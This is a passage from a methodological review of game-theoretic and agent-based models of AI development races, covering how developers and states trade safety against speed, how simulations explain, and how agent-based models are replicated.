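The small number of leading AI developers is a more serious difficulty, because the theorem assumes a very large population. Fernando Vega-Redondo proved in 1997 that when a few firms copy the most profitable among them, they do not end up at the Nash equilibrium of their market. They produce more and earn less than they would at equilibrium, because a firm that expands lowers its rivals' profits more than its own, and the rivals then copy it. The two-firm race with a fine of 0.3 departs from its equilibrium for the same reason. When a firm switches to unsafe development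 against a safe rival, its own earnings fall by 0.34 and its rival's by 0.40. The rival then copies the switch because the unsafe firm is earning more, even though the switch lowered both firms' earnings.

Imitation also requires a race that is run more than once. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, point out that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking at most tasks, is a one-time event that ends the game, so companies could not watch a series of finished races and copy the winners. They can imitate each other's release schedules and testing budgets, which recur with every new model, but that copying would be driven by the profits from ordinary product launches rather than the prize for reaching AGI.

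### What equilibrium asks of the players

Equilibrium analysis has its own difficulties, including how much it assumes players know. In Armstrong and colleagues' game without information, each team sets its safety at μ/(*en*). To calculate this, a team must know the range of possible capabilities (μ), the level of enmity (*e*) and the number of competing teams (*n*), and it must expect every rival to make the same calculation. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and perceive the benefits and risks in the same way. They say future work should relax both assumptions.

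Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat each state as a single rational actor. They concede that the ruling party in the United States also plays an electoral game, which may favour short-term decisions over the country's long-term interest. A simulation could represent the party, the agencies and the companies separately, but solving for an equilibrium among them would be much harder.

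Even small games can be awkward to solve. Fudenberg and Koh's has only two firms, and they chose a profit formula under which only the safety threshold changes the firms' situation over time. They still found cases in which the firms' strategies do not determine what happens. Suppose each firm races at full speed except when its capability exactly equals the safety threshold, where it slows to the threshold's pace. When both firms reach the threshold together, they might stay on it or run past it, and both paths are consistent with their strategies. Fudenberg and Koh had to add rules for which paths count.

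Adding realism makes this worse. Roussel and colleagues list seven possible extensions, including more players, a third option between racing and pausing, and states that disagree about the danger. They warn that more complexity can make a model harder to understand. Han starts from the same difficulty in arguing for simulation.

A modeller who specifies agents' behaviour directly avoids these difficulties but explains less. *Do AI agents trump human agency?* (Monasterio Astobiza, 2025) uses NetLogo, a common program for building agent-based models, to simulate a society of artificial agents rather than a race. The agents are cooperators, defectors, free riders who exploit the efforts of others, and "super-reciprocators" who amplify cooperation. They reached a strong consensus at population densities below 0.4 and became fragmented above 0.8. Cooperation lasted only when a resource setting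 was at least 6.

Unlike the Δ/*e* in Armstrong and colleagues' game, the threshold of 6 comes with no explanation of what would change it to 5 or 8, and finding out would take more runs. The labels also don't explain why an agent that could earn more by free riding would keep cooperating. With a payoff table, a critic could check whether any type of agent would gain by switching to another.

Game theory would not fix every weakness in the study, however. In *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, an essay about the simulation, Monasterio Astobiza argues that there is a trade-off between alignment and human agency. But the simulation's alignment index measures how closely the agents' behaviour converges on common goals, and the essay links the simulation to human decisions only by analogy with automated hiring. The study's abstract is more cautious and warns against mistaking the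 agents' rule-following for intelligence. The two accounts also differ on a basic fact, since the essay mentions 157,000 agents and the abstract 157,097 iterations.

How much foundation a simulation needs therefore depends on its use. A modeller who wants to show that imitation *can* spread unsafe development may assume the imitation. Someone who uses a simulation to choose between policies has to explain how developers would respond to each one, and the most developed way to do that is to derive the response from payoffs and expectations. If a modeller prefers another rule, it is still sensible to find the Nash equilibria in the same payoff table. Where the two methods disagree, the policy advice depends on how developers really decide, and establishing that requires evidence.

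### Whether more information is dangerous

Models that share a game-theoretic foundation can still disagree. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information about capabilities raises the danger. With two teams, and with enmity and the capability range (μ) both set at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if nobody knows any capability and 67 per cent if everyone knows them all. With five teams, it is 80 and 83 per cent. An informed leader bases its safety on its actual lead, which averages μ/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams. Uninformed teams act as if the average lead were μ/*n*, which is larger.

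The teams in this game choose their safety level once. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that a laboratory might sharply increase its investment in safety if its leaders came to believe their work had become dangerous. The reader saw this as a reason to doubt that a team's knowledge of its own progress makes the race riskier.

When firms can change speed at any moment and see what their rival does, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, information has the opposite effect. If capabilities stay hidden until release, a firm that secretly breaks a mutual pause can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive and pacing harder to sustain.

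Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, varied how decisive a race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. They found that public information about capabilities is less risky than private information, except when the race is highly decisive. Armstrong and colleagues' game is at that extreme, because the team with the higher score always wins, however narrow the margin.

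In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan considers a more radical kind of openness, in which all laboratories publish their capability findings at once. No laboratory can then get ahead, and each bears all the danger that its research adds. In the model, they slow to the pace that is best for them jointly. Gan notes that real publication would fall short of this because releases come late and some research stays private. A government deciding whether to require disclosure would therefore need to know whether developers can still react to what they learn, how much a small lead matters, and whether rivals would see a result or be able to use it.

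### Whether racing is inevitable

The models differ just as much on whether rivals can stop racing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the United States and China. In the one-shot game, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds accumulating existential and systemic risks.

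The earlier RAND report by Abraham and colleagues shows how a shared risk can have this effect. Two countries each choose baseline or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still reaches AGI first with probability *x*, below one half. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the expected payoffs are as follows.

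| Country's expected payoff | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6 | 4 − *c* |
| Accelerated | 8 − *c* | 6 − *c* |

If *c* is 1, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 3, a country whose rival stays at baseline earns 6 by also staying at baseline and 5 by accelerating, so mutual restraint is also an equilibrium. The boundary between the two cases is *c* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which equals 2 here.

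Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large *c* becomes, because 6 − *c* is always more than 4 − *c*. This follows from the assumption that one accelerating country is enough to impose the whole cost on both. A country that slows down alone therefore lowers its chance of winning without reducing the cost. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if the danger were greater when both accelerate.

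They also disagree with Root about repetition. In their repeated game, the countries earn returns in every round before AGI arrives, and each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, this threat can keep both countries from accelerating, provided that interim returns are higher when both stay at baseline than when both accelerate. Whether repetition helps therefore depends partly on the profits and military benefits of AI developed before AGI, not only on the value of AGI itself.

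Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, can be in a state's own interest. Their paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. In their model each state either races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with no risk if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe lowers every state's payoff by *C*, which can be greater than 1.

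For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with the paper's uncertainty parameter σ set at 0.1, the formulas give two thresholds for *C*. Below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, both racing and both pausing are equilibria. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if its rival races. This last outcome can't occur in Abraham and colleagues' game. It occurs here because the risk depends on the winner's choice, so a state that pauses alone reduces the danger if it still wins.

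If one state is far enough ahead to have a 95 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice, it pauses at any value of *C*, but the weaker state keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.9. Racing raises the weaker state's chance of winning from 5 to 19 per cent.

The thresholds are very sensitive to σ. Doubling it to 0.2 lowers them from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins, and σ controls how much a lead counts. Even if both states pause, the model assumes that they eventually finish the race and that the winner's system is perfectly safe. A permanent ban would be a different game because neither state would win the prize.

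Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes as evidence that *C* is rising. These sources suggest growing concern, but they don't show whether governments think a catastrophe would be one, three or nine times as bad as victory would be good.

### How much a disaster costs the players

The size of that cost matters in other race games too. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, a disaster is worth 0, the same as losing at full enmity. If a disaster cost an additional *C*, the overtaking calculation would give the leader a safety level of Δ(1 + *C*)/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with enmity and the capability range both at 1, the chance of disaster would change as follows.

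| Cost of a disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than losing (*C* = 0) | 50% | 67% |
| Worse than losing by the value of a win (*C* = 1) | 0% | 42% |

Information still raises the danger after the change, but two uninformed teams no longer end up with an even chance of disaster.

In Gan's model, laboratories lose only their potential earnings in a disaster. The winner gets four times what the loser gets, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Fudenberg and Koh also model firms that lose only their future profits, but note that pacing would be easier to support if firms took social losses into account. This partly explains why companies race in some models while states might agree to pause in others. A company can't lose more than everything it has, but a government may also count its citizens' deaths as a loss.

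In Gan's model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from automated coding to AI that surpasses top human experts, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 6 per cent. Under that rule, the laboratories delay another month if doing so reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 per cent, the monthly discount rate. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of at least 8.3 per cent. Of that, 0.25 points come from discounting, 0.5 from each laboratory counting only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

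The contest's large share mostly results from how Gan set up the model. He assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, then adjusted the contest's sensitivity to arrival dates until they did. At that pace a month of delay is worth 8.3 per cent, and the other two forces account for only 0.75, so the contest had to account for the rest. Gan acknowledges this and calls the inputs a scenario, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

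Halving the contest's sensitivity gives a transition of 29 months and a 49 per cent chance of catastrophe, while doubling it gives 15 months and 81 per cent. The contest accounts for 91 per cent of the extra danger from racing if Gan removes it first, but 39 per cent if he first makes each laboratory count all the danger it creates.

The effect of adding competitors depends less on these choices. In Gan's model the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 with three and 81 with four. If each new laboratory brings a fixed amount of danger, individual laboratories may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five laboratories. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues and with Han and colleagues. However, Gan's contest gives a late laboratory some chance of the prize, so the result does not require a race in which the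 first to finish takes everything.

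## A simulation as a proposed theory

A modeller who does not derive developers' behaviour from game theory still has to explain what the simulation's results mean. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, for example, safe development survives better on networks with hubs. This is certainly true of the program. Whether we can also learn something about AI companies from it depends on what a simulation can establish, which modellers and philosophers of science disagree about.

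### Between deduction and induction

*Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences* (Axelrod, 2003) describes simulation as a third way of doing science, alongside deduction and induction. Deduction proves what follows from assumptions, and induction finds patterns in observations. A simulation starts from explicit assumptions, as a proof does, but it produces data that the researcher must then search for patterns. Axelrod calls this a way of doing thought experiments. He also suspects that social scientists assume rational choice mainly because it often lets them deduce results, not because they find it realistic.

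The race models contain both derived results and patterns observed in simulations. Han and colleagues derived a formula for the upper edge of the dilemma zone, 1 − 1/(3*s*), that covers every speed. The effect of hubs is a pattern in the output of many runs. For short races, Cimpeanu and colleagues list 17 speeds and 21 levels of risk, or 357 combinations, but only one value each for the prize, the cost of safety and the strength of selection. The pattern is not guaranteed to hold at other values.

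Joshua Epstein, who co-created Sugarscape, an early simulation of a whole artificial society, thinks it is a mistake to contrast simulation with deduction. In *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*, Epstein (2005) argues that every run is a strict deduction, because the computer works out each state from the previous one by fixed rules. Even its random numbers come from a deterministic formula. This is correct for a single run, but a run proves only what happens for one set of inputs. Any general claim still has to extrapolate from the runs that researchers have made.

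A simulation is also harder to understand than a proof. Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich (2010), in *The Philosophy and Epistemology of Simulation*, report that economists largely avoid simulations for this reason, since they believe they come to understand a model by working through a derivation. Anyone can see from 1 − 1/(3*s*) that faster unsafe development widens the range of risks at which it spreads. The hub result appears only as a change of colour on a chart, so someone has to work out its cause separately.

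### Growing a pattern to explain it

Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, makes a stronger claim for simulation, arguing that nobody has explained how a social pattern arises until they have grown it from the behaviour of individuals. He accepts that a Nash equilibrium arguably explains why a pattern persists once people are in it, but not how they got there or whether they could have done so in a reasonable time.

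His own example is a bargaining model in which equal shares are provably the most likely long-run norm. The time needed to reach that norm from an unequal start grows exponentially with the number of agents and the length of their memories, and it is already immense for 100 agents who each remember ten encounters.

The same problem affects the evolutionary race model. Han and colleagues calculate how much time a population spends on each strategy in the very long run. Suppose all 100 teams in a short race start out unsafe, with a setback risk of 0.8 and the β of 0.1 used in the main charts. These values fall in the compliance zone, where copying is supposed to lead to safety. But the first team to try safety earns 1.8 per round while its unsafe rivals earn about 15, and by the copying formula its strategy spreads to the whole population less than once in a trillion attempts. At a risk of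 0.9, it spreads about once in a thousand attempts. So at 0.8 the model doesn't explain how an industry that began unsafe could become safe within any useful time, even though the population is mostly safe in the long-run average.

Epstein calls a set of rules that produces the right pattern only a candidate explanation, because the real pattern may form in a different way. He gives the example of a mathematical procedure that draws a convincing fern by starting with the tip, then adding a few outer branches and eventually a piece of root, which is not how ferns grow. Epstein (2023), in *Inverse Generative Social Science*, also requires the agents to be psychologically plausible, which in tense situations such as financial panics means giving them emotions as well as limited reasoning.

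### The model as a hypothesis

Gallagher and Bryson (2017), in *Agent-based Modelling*, describe a working model as a theory of the system and its validation as a kind of hypothesis testing. They ask whether the model behaves like its target, and whether everything the agents have or can do corresponds to something plausible in reality. The data used to design the model should not be used again to test it.

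They also have a useful answer to the complaint that a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit anything. If the model works only when a parameter has a certain value that the original theory did not mention, that value becomes a new prediction of the theory. The hub effect that Cimpeanu and colleagues found depends on developers comparing total earnings. Read as a theory, their model therefore makes the testable prediction that developers copy the laboratory with the largest total earnings, even if another one does better in each market it enters.

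A simulation of the Anasazi, a farming people who lived in a valley in Arizona, shows how such a theory can fail. Epstein and his colleagues reconstructed the valley's climate and soils and gave simulated households rules for choosing where to live and farm. The simulated population was generally too large, but it rose and fell at about the right times between 800 and 1300. When the real valley emptied around 1300, however, some simulated households stayed. The team took this as a sign that farming conditions alone did not drive the Anasazi out, and that social ties or institutions probably played a part.

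This was possible because archaeologists had a record of household numbers and locations over five centuries. There is no comparable record that could contradict a race model in which most developers end up cutting safety. Gallagher and Bryson allow that a rough resemblance may be enough for the first model in a field, since there is no better explanation to compare it with. That is a reason to keep working on the model, but it doesn't justify basing a law on it.

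Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich are more sceptical. They argue that simulations often fail to give even a partial explanation, which would isolate some of an event's real causes. Such simulations give only a potential explanation, meaning causes that could have produced the event. In one simulation they discuss, traders come to accept goods that they don't want to consume but that are cheap to store, and these goods begin to work as money. The simulation shows that money could arise this way under certain conditions, but not that those conditions ever held.

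Grüne-Yanoff also doubts that finding one possible mechanism helps much in identifying the real one, because too many others are possible. Epstein calls having several candidates "an embarrassment of riches" and expects experiments to decide between them. In his experience, finding even one set of rules that produces a given pattern is hard. The number that fit probably depends on how detailed the pattern is. A great many sets of rules can make competitors cut corners, while few will reproduce five centuries of settlement in one valley.

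### Two rules that predict different responses to a fine

The two-firm race is simple enough to show this. As before, the setback risk is 0.6, and one firm starts safe and the other unsafe. Under the original rule, the firm with lower average earnings copies the firm with higher average earnings. Suppose instead that the firm that made less progress copies the firm that made more, regardless of earnings.

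An unsafe firm is both faster and richer than a safe rival, so under either rule the safe firm switches to the unsafe strategy. If the firms start with the same strategy, neither rule changes it. The two rules therefore produce identical histories from every starting point, and nobody could tell from a record of such races which rule the firms followed.

A fine of 0.4 leaves the unsafe firm earning slightly less than the safe one. Firms that copy the higher earner now become safe, but firms that copy whichever firm is progressing faster still become unsafe and pay the fine.

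| Outcome when one firm starts safe and one unsafe | No fine | Fine of 0.4 | No fine, setback risk 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms copy the higher earner | Both unsafe | Both safe | Both safe |
| Firms copy the faster developer | Both unsafe | Both unsafe | Both unsafe |

In the last column, where the setback risk is 0.8, an unsafe firm still makes more progress than a safe one but earns less on average, so the two rules lead to different choices even without a fine. Researchers could have people play the race at that risk and see which firm they follow. The progress rule is plausible, since Fernández Domingos and Han found that falling behind pushed their participants towards unsafe development.

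Epstein's 2023 essay explains why this matters more for policy than for forecasting. Predicting the total may not require knowing the mechanism, but changing the outcome by changing what individuals know or do requires understanding how they decide. Either copying rule would correctly forecast that two competing firms will cut safety, but a regulator who used the wrong one to set the fine would get the opposite of the expected result.

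When nobody knows which rule is right, a cautious policy maker might choose the policy with the least bad worst case. Without a fine, each firm earns 0.8 under either rule. With the fine, each earns 1.0 if firms copy earnings but only 0.4 if they copy progress. Judged by the firms' earnings, the cautious choice is therefore to have no fine, but it would be to have the fine if the modeller had never thought of the progress rule. Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich see this as a general weakness of advice based on sets of possible scenarios, because a single outlandish scenario can determine which policy is chosen. Grüne-Yanoff's remedy is a theory that limits which scenarios a modeller may include. This is a practical reason to base a simulation on some theory, though not necessarily game theory.

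### Choices the theory does not mention

Writing a program also means settling questions that its author may never have considered part of the theory. Suppose each firm in the two-firm race plays the best reply to its rival's last move. At a setback risk of 0.6, the best reply is to copy that move. One firm again starts safe and the other unsafe.

The description "firms play the best reply to their rival" fits three programs with different outcomes. If both firms revise their choices at the same moment, they swap strategies forever. If they take turns, both end up unsafe when the safe firm goes first and safe when the unsafe firm goes first.

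Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich report a well-known case of this in a simulation of the prisoner's dilemma on a grid. A single defector started surrounded by cooperators. When the players updated at once, cooperation was still widespread after 200 rounds. When they updated one at a time, it had vanished after about 100. Unless the timing corresponds to something real, such a simulation doesn't explain cooperation. The developers in Cimpeanu and colleagues' model update one at a time. Cimpeanu and colleagues avoided this problem by also trying simultaneous updates, and they report similar results.

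Anzola argues in *The Theory-Practice Gap in the Evaluation of Agent-Based Social Simulations* that choices like these show that the usual separation of verification from validation misdescribes what modellers do. The distinction comes from software engineering in the 1970s, when computer scientists were checking algorithms, not trying to learn about the outside world. It treats coding as a translation of the model's description into a programming language, which would require fixed rules like those that turn "All men are mortal" into logical notation. No such rules exist for turning a statement about how firms behave into code, so the programmer has to rely on beliefs about the firms.

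Anzola compares two common checks that textbooks count as verification. In one, the modeller runs the program with no agents and checks that nothing happens, which requires almost no knowledge of the subject. In the other, the modeller enters values for which the right outcome is known. If the results don't match, the fault may lie in the code, the idea behind it or the data, and deciding which requires a judgement about the real system. He would therefore call the purely technical checks debugging or calibration, and treat everything else as validation. He also regards simulation as ordinary inductive research, in which confidence in the instrument and in the results grow together, rejecting the idea that it gives a third kind of knowledge.

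The two-firm race supports much of this. Checking the code against the description cannot settle whether the firms compare their average earnings or what they actually earned that round, because that is a question about how firms judge success. But some errors fit the old definition of verification. The reversed inequality signs in the network article and the missing risk factor in Han and colleagues' preprint both conflict with the researchers' own stated rules, and a reader can find them without taking a view on how AI companies behave. Anzola compares technical testing to the pilot tests that most studies leave out of their reports. But the missing factor halved one of the preprint's thresholds, so this kind of checking is worth reporting in race models, whether or not it is called verification.

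### How the claims are worded

If a race simulation is a proposed theory, its authors should word its results as conditional, name the assumptions the results depend on, and say what observation would count against them. Cimpeanu and colleagues word their results conditionally in their abstract, where they call the race "idealised" and say that conflicts ease *when* participants differ strongly in their connections and influence. Later they admit they can't be sure what the real network of developers looks like or how long the race will last.

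Other passages in the paper are less careful. They state that a small minority of influential developers can drastically reduce the tensions of the race in almost all cases, and they suggest making the network more unequal as a way out of those tensions. The abstract also omits the assumption that developers compare total earnings, although the effect largely depends on it. The paper calls for careful investigation of the real network, which would show whether the model applies but not whether its mechanism is right. To test the mechanism, researchers could look at cases where the network has hubs and the risk is in the upper part of the dilemma zone. The model predicts that safe practices at a hub will last once its neighbours have copied them, and that unsafe practices there will tend not to. If both lasted equally well, that would count against the mechanism.

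Members of the same group also described their work in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. The article covers their findings on short and long races, not the network study. It calls the model theoretical and the races hypothetical, but it also says that the researchers changed variables "to predict how real-world AI races might pan out" and that the agents' randomly assigned behaviour mimics that of real competitors.

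The article also leaves out conditions. It reports that in quick races the competitors programmed to ignore safety always won, and concludes that it would make sense to regulate such races. In Han and colleagues' original model, that advice applies only in the dilemma zone, at intermediate levels of risk. The article tells readers that a regulator needs to know how long a race will last, but not that the advice also depends on the risk, which is at least as hard to find out.

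A newspaper could have printed the claim with its conditions. If developers imitate whoever earns more, and the first to finish takes everything, then in a short race with a moderate risk of disaster they will cut safety, even though they would all earn more if they were all careful.

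## Replication and single-team modelling

Even a carefully worded conditional claim can be wrong in two ways. Developers may not imitate whoever earns more, or the conclusion may not follow from the assumptions about imitation and the prize, because the program contains a mistake or does something its description omits. Replication addresses only the second problem. If another team writes its own program from the published rules and gets the same result, a coding error by the first team probably didn't produce it.

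### How close is close enough

A simulation with random elements gives different output on every run, so a replicator has to decide what counts as the same result. Axelrod and three colleagues, Epstein among them, defined three standards in 1996. The AI race on a network that Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated can illustrate them:

- Numerical identity means that both programs produce exactly the same numbers, such as the same count of unsafe developers after every step. For this they need the same random number generator, started from the same point.
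- Distributional equivalence means that statistical tests cannot tell the two sets of results apart. Over many runs, the share of unsafe developers would have a similar average and a similar spread.
- Relational equivalence means only that the results change in the same direction. In both programs, safe development would survive at more levels of risk when the network has hubs.

Axelrod considers the weakest standard, the relational one, good enough in some cases, because the important results of simulations are often qualitative. It may not be good enough for decisions about regulation. In Han and colleagues' short race, copying leads to safety once the risk of a setback exceeds 0.78. Suppose that threshold were 0.6 in a rebuilt program. Higher risk would still lead to more safety, so the rebuild would meet the relational standard. But at a risk of 0.7, regulation would be needed only in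 the original.

### Rebuilding the ethnocentrism model

*Making Models Match* (Wilensky and Rand, 2007) gives an unusually frank account of replicating a model by Robert Axelrod and Ross Hammond, which shows how favouring one's own group can spread. The agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 sites, and each has one of four colours. Each agent inherits one rule for whether to help neighbours of its own colour and another for neighbours of other colours. Helping lowers an agent's chance of reproducing by one percentage point and raises the neighbour's by three. By the end of a run, about three-quarters of the agents were ethnocentric, meaning that they helped only neighbours of their own colour.

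Wilensky wrote his first version while listening to Axelrod present the model in 2003, and it seemed to confirm the result. One of Axelrod's graduate students then repeated the original experiments on it, with ten runs for each program, and two of the three main measures didn't match.

| Average over ten runs | Original | First comparison | Measures corrected | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
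| Actions consistent with ethnocentrism | 88.5% | 88.1% | 87.0% | 88.7% |
| Cooperative actions | 74.2% | 79.7% | 80.0% | 76.8% |
| Ethnocentric agents | 76.3% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 74.7% |

Rand first suspected the way agents interact. In the original model, agents decided one after another whether to help, while in Wilensky's version each pair decided simultaneously. Rand changed the timing, but it made no difference. He and Wilensky then proved that the timing couldn't matter, because each agent's chance of reproducing at the end of the stage is the same either way.

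Next he found that the comparison was faulty because the student had misread some variable names in Wilensky's program. She thought "cc-count" was the number of times two agents cooperated, but it counted the agents who help everyone. Correcting the measures moved the results slightly further from the original.

Wilensky and Rand then compared the two programs side by side and noticed that the events came in a different order. In the original, agents interact before they reproduce, but in the copy, new immigrants reached the reproduction stage before they had interacted, so they had fewer offspring and the population was smaller. Small populations vary more from run to run, which was consistent with the copy's results being too spread out. Fixing the order helped, but not enough. Finally, Hammond pointed out that the original shuffled the agents before they reproduced, while the copy always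 went through them in the same order. Offspring need an empty site next to their parent, so the same agents always had first choice of the space in the copy.

With the shuffling added, two of the three measures matched. Cooperation still differed by 2.6 percentage points, more than chance would explain. Wilensky and Rand accepted the difference because the original paper's main claim concerned ethnocentrism, although they had agreed in advance to match all three measures.

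Their statistics also contain at least one wrong number. They report that after they corrected the measures, even the first row of the table differed detectably from the original, with a t-value of 6.0. A t-value is the difference between two averages divided by its likely chance variation, and with ten runs each, a value below about 2.1 could easily arise by chance. The averages and standard deviations printed next to the 6.0 give a t-value of only 1.6.

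Ten runs also make a weak test. If each program had run 100 times with the same averages and spread, the remaining gap of 1.6 points in the share of ethnocentric agents would have been statistically significant. Axelrod warns that anyone who wants to show that two models agree has an incentive to run them only a few times. He recommends deciding beforehand how large a difference would matter, then doing enough runs to detect it.

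The last two differences were departures from Axelrod and Hammond's written description, in which agents interact before they reproduce and reproduce in random order. Wilensky had started from the talk instead, so the replication mainly corrected his version of the model. It also unintentionally tested the original model's robustness, and more than two-thirds of the agents were ethnocentric in every version.

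### A model that nobody could match

Wilensky and Rand could ask Hammond what his program did, but another team, which tried to rebuild Epstein's Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma in 2010, couldn't reach Epstein and worked only from his published description. In this model, 100 agents start on a grid of 900 sites. Each agent either always cooperates or always defects. Agents move around, play against their neighbours, die if their resources fall below zero, and reproduce once they have accumulated enough. Epstein found that cooperators soon dominate, reaching about 800.

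The team's first version showed the same pattern, but the numbers of cooperators and defectors fluctuated more and failed the statistical test. So the team listed seven features that the description left open or that seemed unlikely to matter, and programmed two options for each, which gave 128 versions of the program. They ran each version 200 times in two settings, one with no limit on agents' lifespans and one with a maximum lifespan of 100 periods.

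With the age limit, six versions passed. All six had agents act one at a time, allowed an agent to die during another agent's turn, and gave newborns a random age. The random age for newborns surprised the team, who had doubted that Epstein meant to include newborns when he wrote that an agent's initial age is random. Without the age limit, no version matched. Epstein may have left out an assumption, or the team may have made a mistake that all 128 versions shared.

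The team also measured how much each switch mattered, by comparing 64 pairs of versions that differed only in that feature.

| Feature | Pairs that differed, no age limit | Pairs that differed, with age limit |
|---|---|---|
| When dead agents leave the grid | 64 | 64 |
| Whether agents act one at a time or all together | 64 | 64 |
| Whether an agent can die during another's turn | 55 | 60 |
| Whether parents pay for their offspring's starting resources | 64 | 52 |
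| How the program shuffles the agents | 40 | 47 |
| Whether newborns have a random age | 1 | 64 |
| Which random number generator the program uses | 5 | 2 |

The random number generator had no visible effect, since a handful of differences would appear by chance. The first three features concern only the timing of events within a single time step, yet they changed the results in nearly every comparison. A race model involves similar choices, such as whether a setback occurs before or after the firms compare their earnings.

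Even the six matches are uncertain. Epstein ran each setting 30 times and published only averages and measures of spread. With so few original runs, the test had a 44 per cent chance of detecting the smallest difference the team cared about, and no number of new runs could have raised this much above 50 per cent. The team therefore recommends that modellers publish the result of every run. Anyone rebuilding a race simulation from only a colour chart of averages would have even less data to compare against.

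### What goes wrong in published models

Axelrod took part in two broader replication projects. In the first, Epstein and Robert Axtell adapted Sugarscape, their simulated society, to reproduce Axelrod's model of how cultures spread. The work took about 60 hours, including the analysis. The two programs still differed slightly in how agents took turns. Axelrod's picked agents at random, so some could act twice before others had acted once, while Sugarscape gave every agent one turn per round. This difference noticeably changed the results in some very long runs.

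In the second project, Axelrod, Michael Cohen and Rick Riolo rebuilt eight well-known models, including Schelling's model of segregation. They achieved relational equivalence for all eight. But they also found problems in the original publications:

- ambiguous descriptions, for example of the order in which agents update or what happens in a tie;
- gaps, such as a variable with three possible values that seemed from the text to have two;
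- clear statements that were wrong, including an article whose main text contradicted its appendix;
- trouble with the code itself, from a smudged printout to two computers that disagreed on whether 9/3 equals 2 + 1.

None of these problems substantially changed a published conclusion. That is reassuring, although the three replicators had chosen the models partly because they were simple and easy to obtain, and more complicated ones could have fared worse. The replicators settled some ambiguities by checking which reading reproduced the published data. Axelrod calls this dangerous, especially when several ambiguities combine. When there are 128 possible versions and the test is weak, a wrong version can match the published data.

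### Rerunning, rebuilding and starting from other assumptions

Rerunning the original code is the easiest check. Vandin (2025), in *Replicated Computations Results (RCR) Report for “Towards Standardizing Validation Practices”*, did this for a journal of the Association for Computing Machinery, using a tool for validating agent-based models. Vandin downloaded the tool, installed the version of Python it needed, and reproduced every experiment in the journal article's table of results within seconds. The article received a badge for reproduced results.

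Rerunning the original code shows that the reported numbers come from it, but a mistake in the code will produce the same wrong numbers again. For example, a program that used the payoff in Han and colleagues' preprint, which omits the setback risk, would give a threshold of 0.25 instead of 0.5 on every run.

A team that rebuilds the model may catch an error in the payoff table if it derives the payoffs from the stated rules, but it will reproduce the error if it copies the table into its own program.

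Researchers can also reach the same result from different assumptions. The models of Armstrong and colleagues, Han and colleagues, and Gan make different assumptions about how developers decide, but in all three, adding competitors can be dangerous. A mistake in one model cannot explain why the other two produce the same result. But the agreement doesn't show that any particular program is correct, and it can't rule out a false assumption that all three share, such as treating each developer as a single actor with a single aim.

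A successful replication shows that the result follows from the described rules, but it gives no evidence that AI developers follow those rules. Wilensky and Rand argue that replication also helps with validation, since rebuilding a model means rethinking what each part represents. When they discovered that the agents acted in a fixed order, for instance, they asked whether real people always do so, and decided that they don't. Similarly, someone who rebuilt the network race would have to program a single set of links for both competition and imitation, and might well ask whether laboratories copy only their direct rivals. Answering that question requires evidence about laboratories.

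Outsiders may also try settings that the original team did not. Wilensky and Rand cite two replications that raised doubts about a model's validity, and recommend exploring values beyond the published ones. Cimpeanu and colleagues kept the strength of selection at one value throughout the network race, so it is an obvious setting to vary.

### Who checks the race models

The evolutionary race models come from a group of researchers who often work together. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts wrote the original model, and all four also co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, the network study led by Cimpeanu. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) studies a different game, in which developers choose whether to build safe AI, regulators whether to enforce the rules, media commentators whether to investigate, and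 users whether to follow the commentators' advice. Han and Cimpeanu are among that paper's 18 authors.

| Paper | Authors | Equations | Published details for a rebuild | Check by the authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Han, Pereira, Santos, Lenaerts | Original race | Payoffs, copying rule, parameter values | Computed results against their own algebra |
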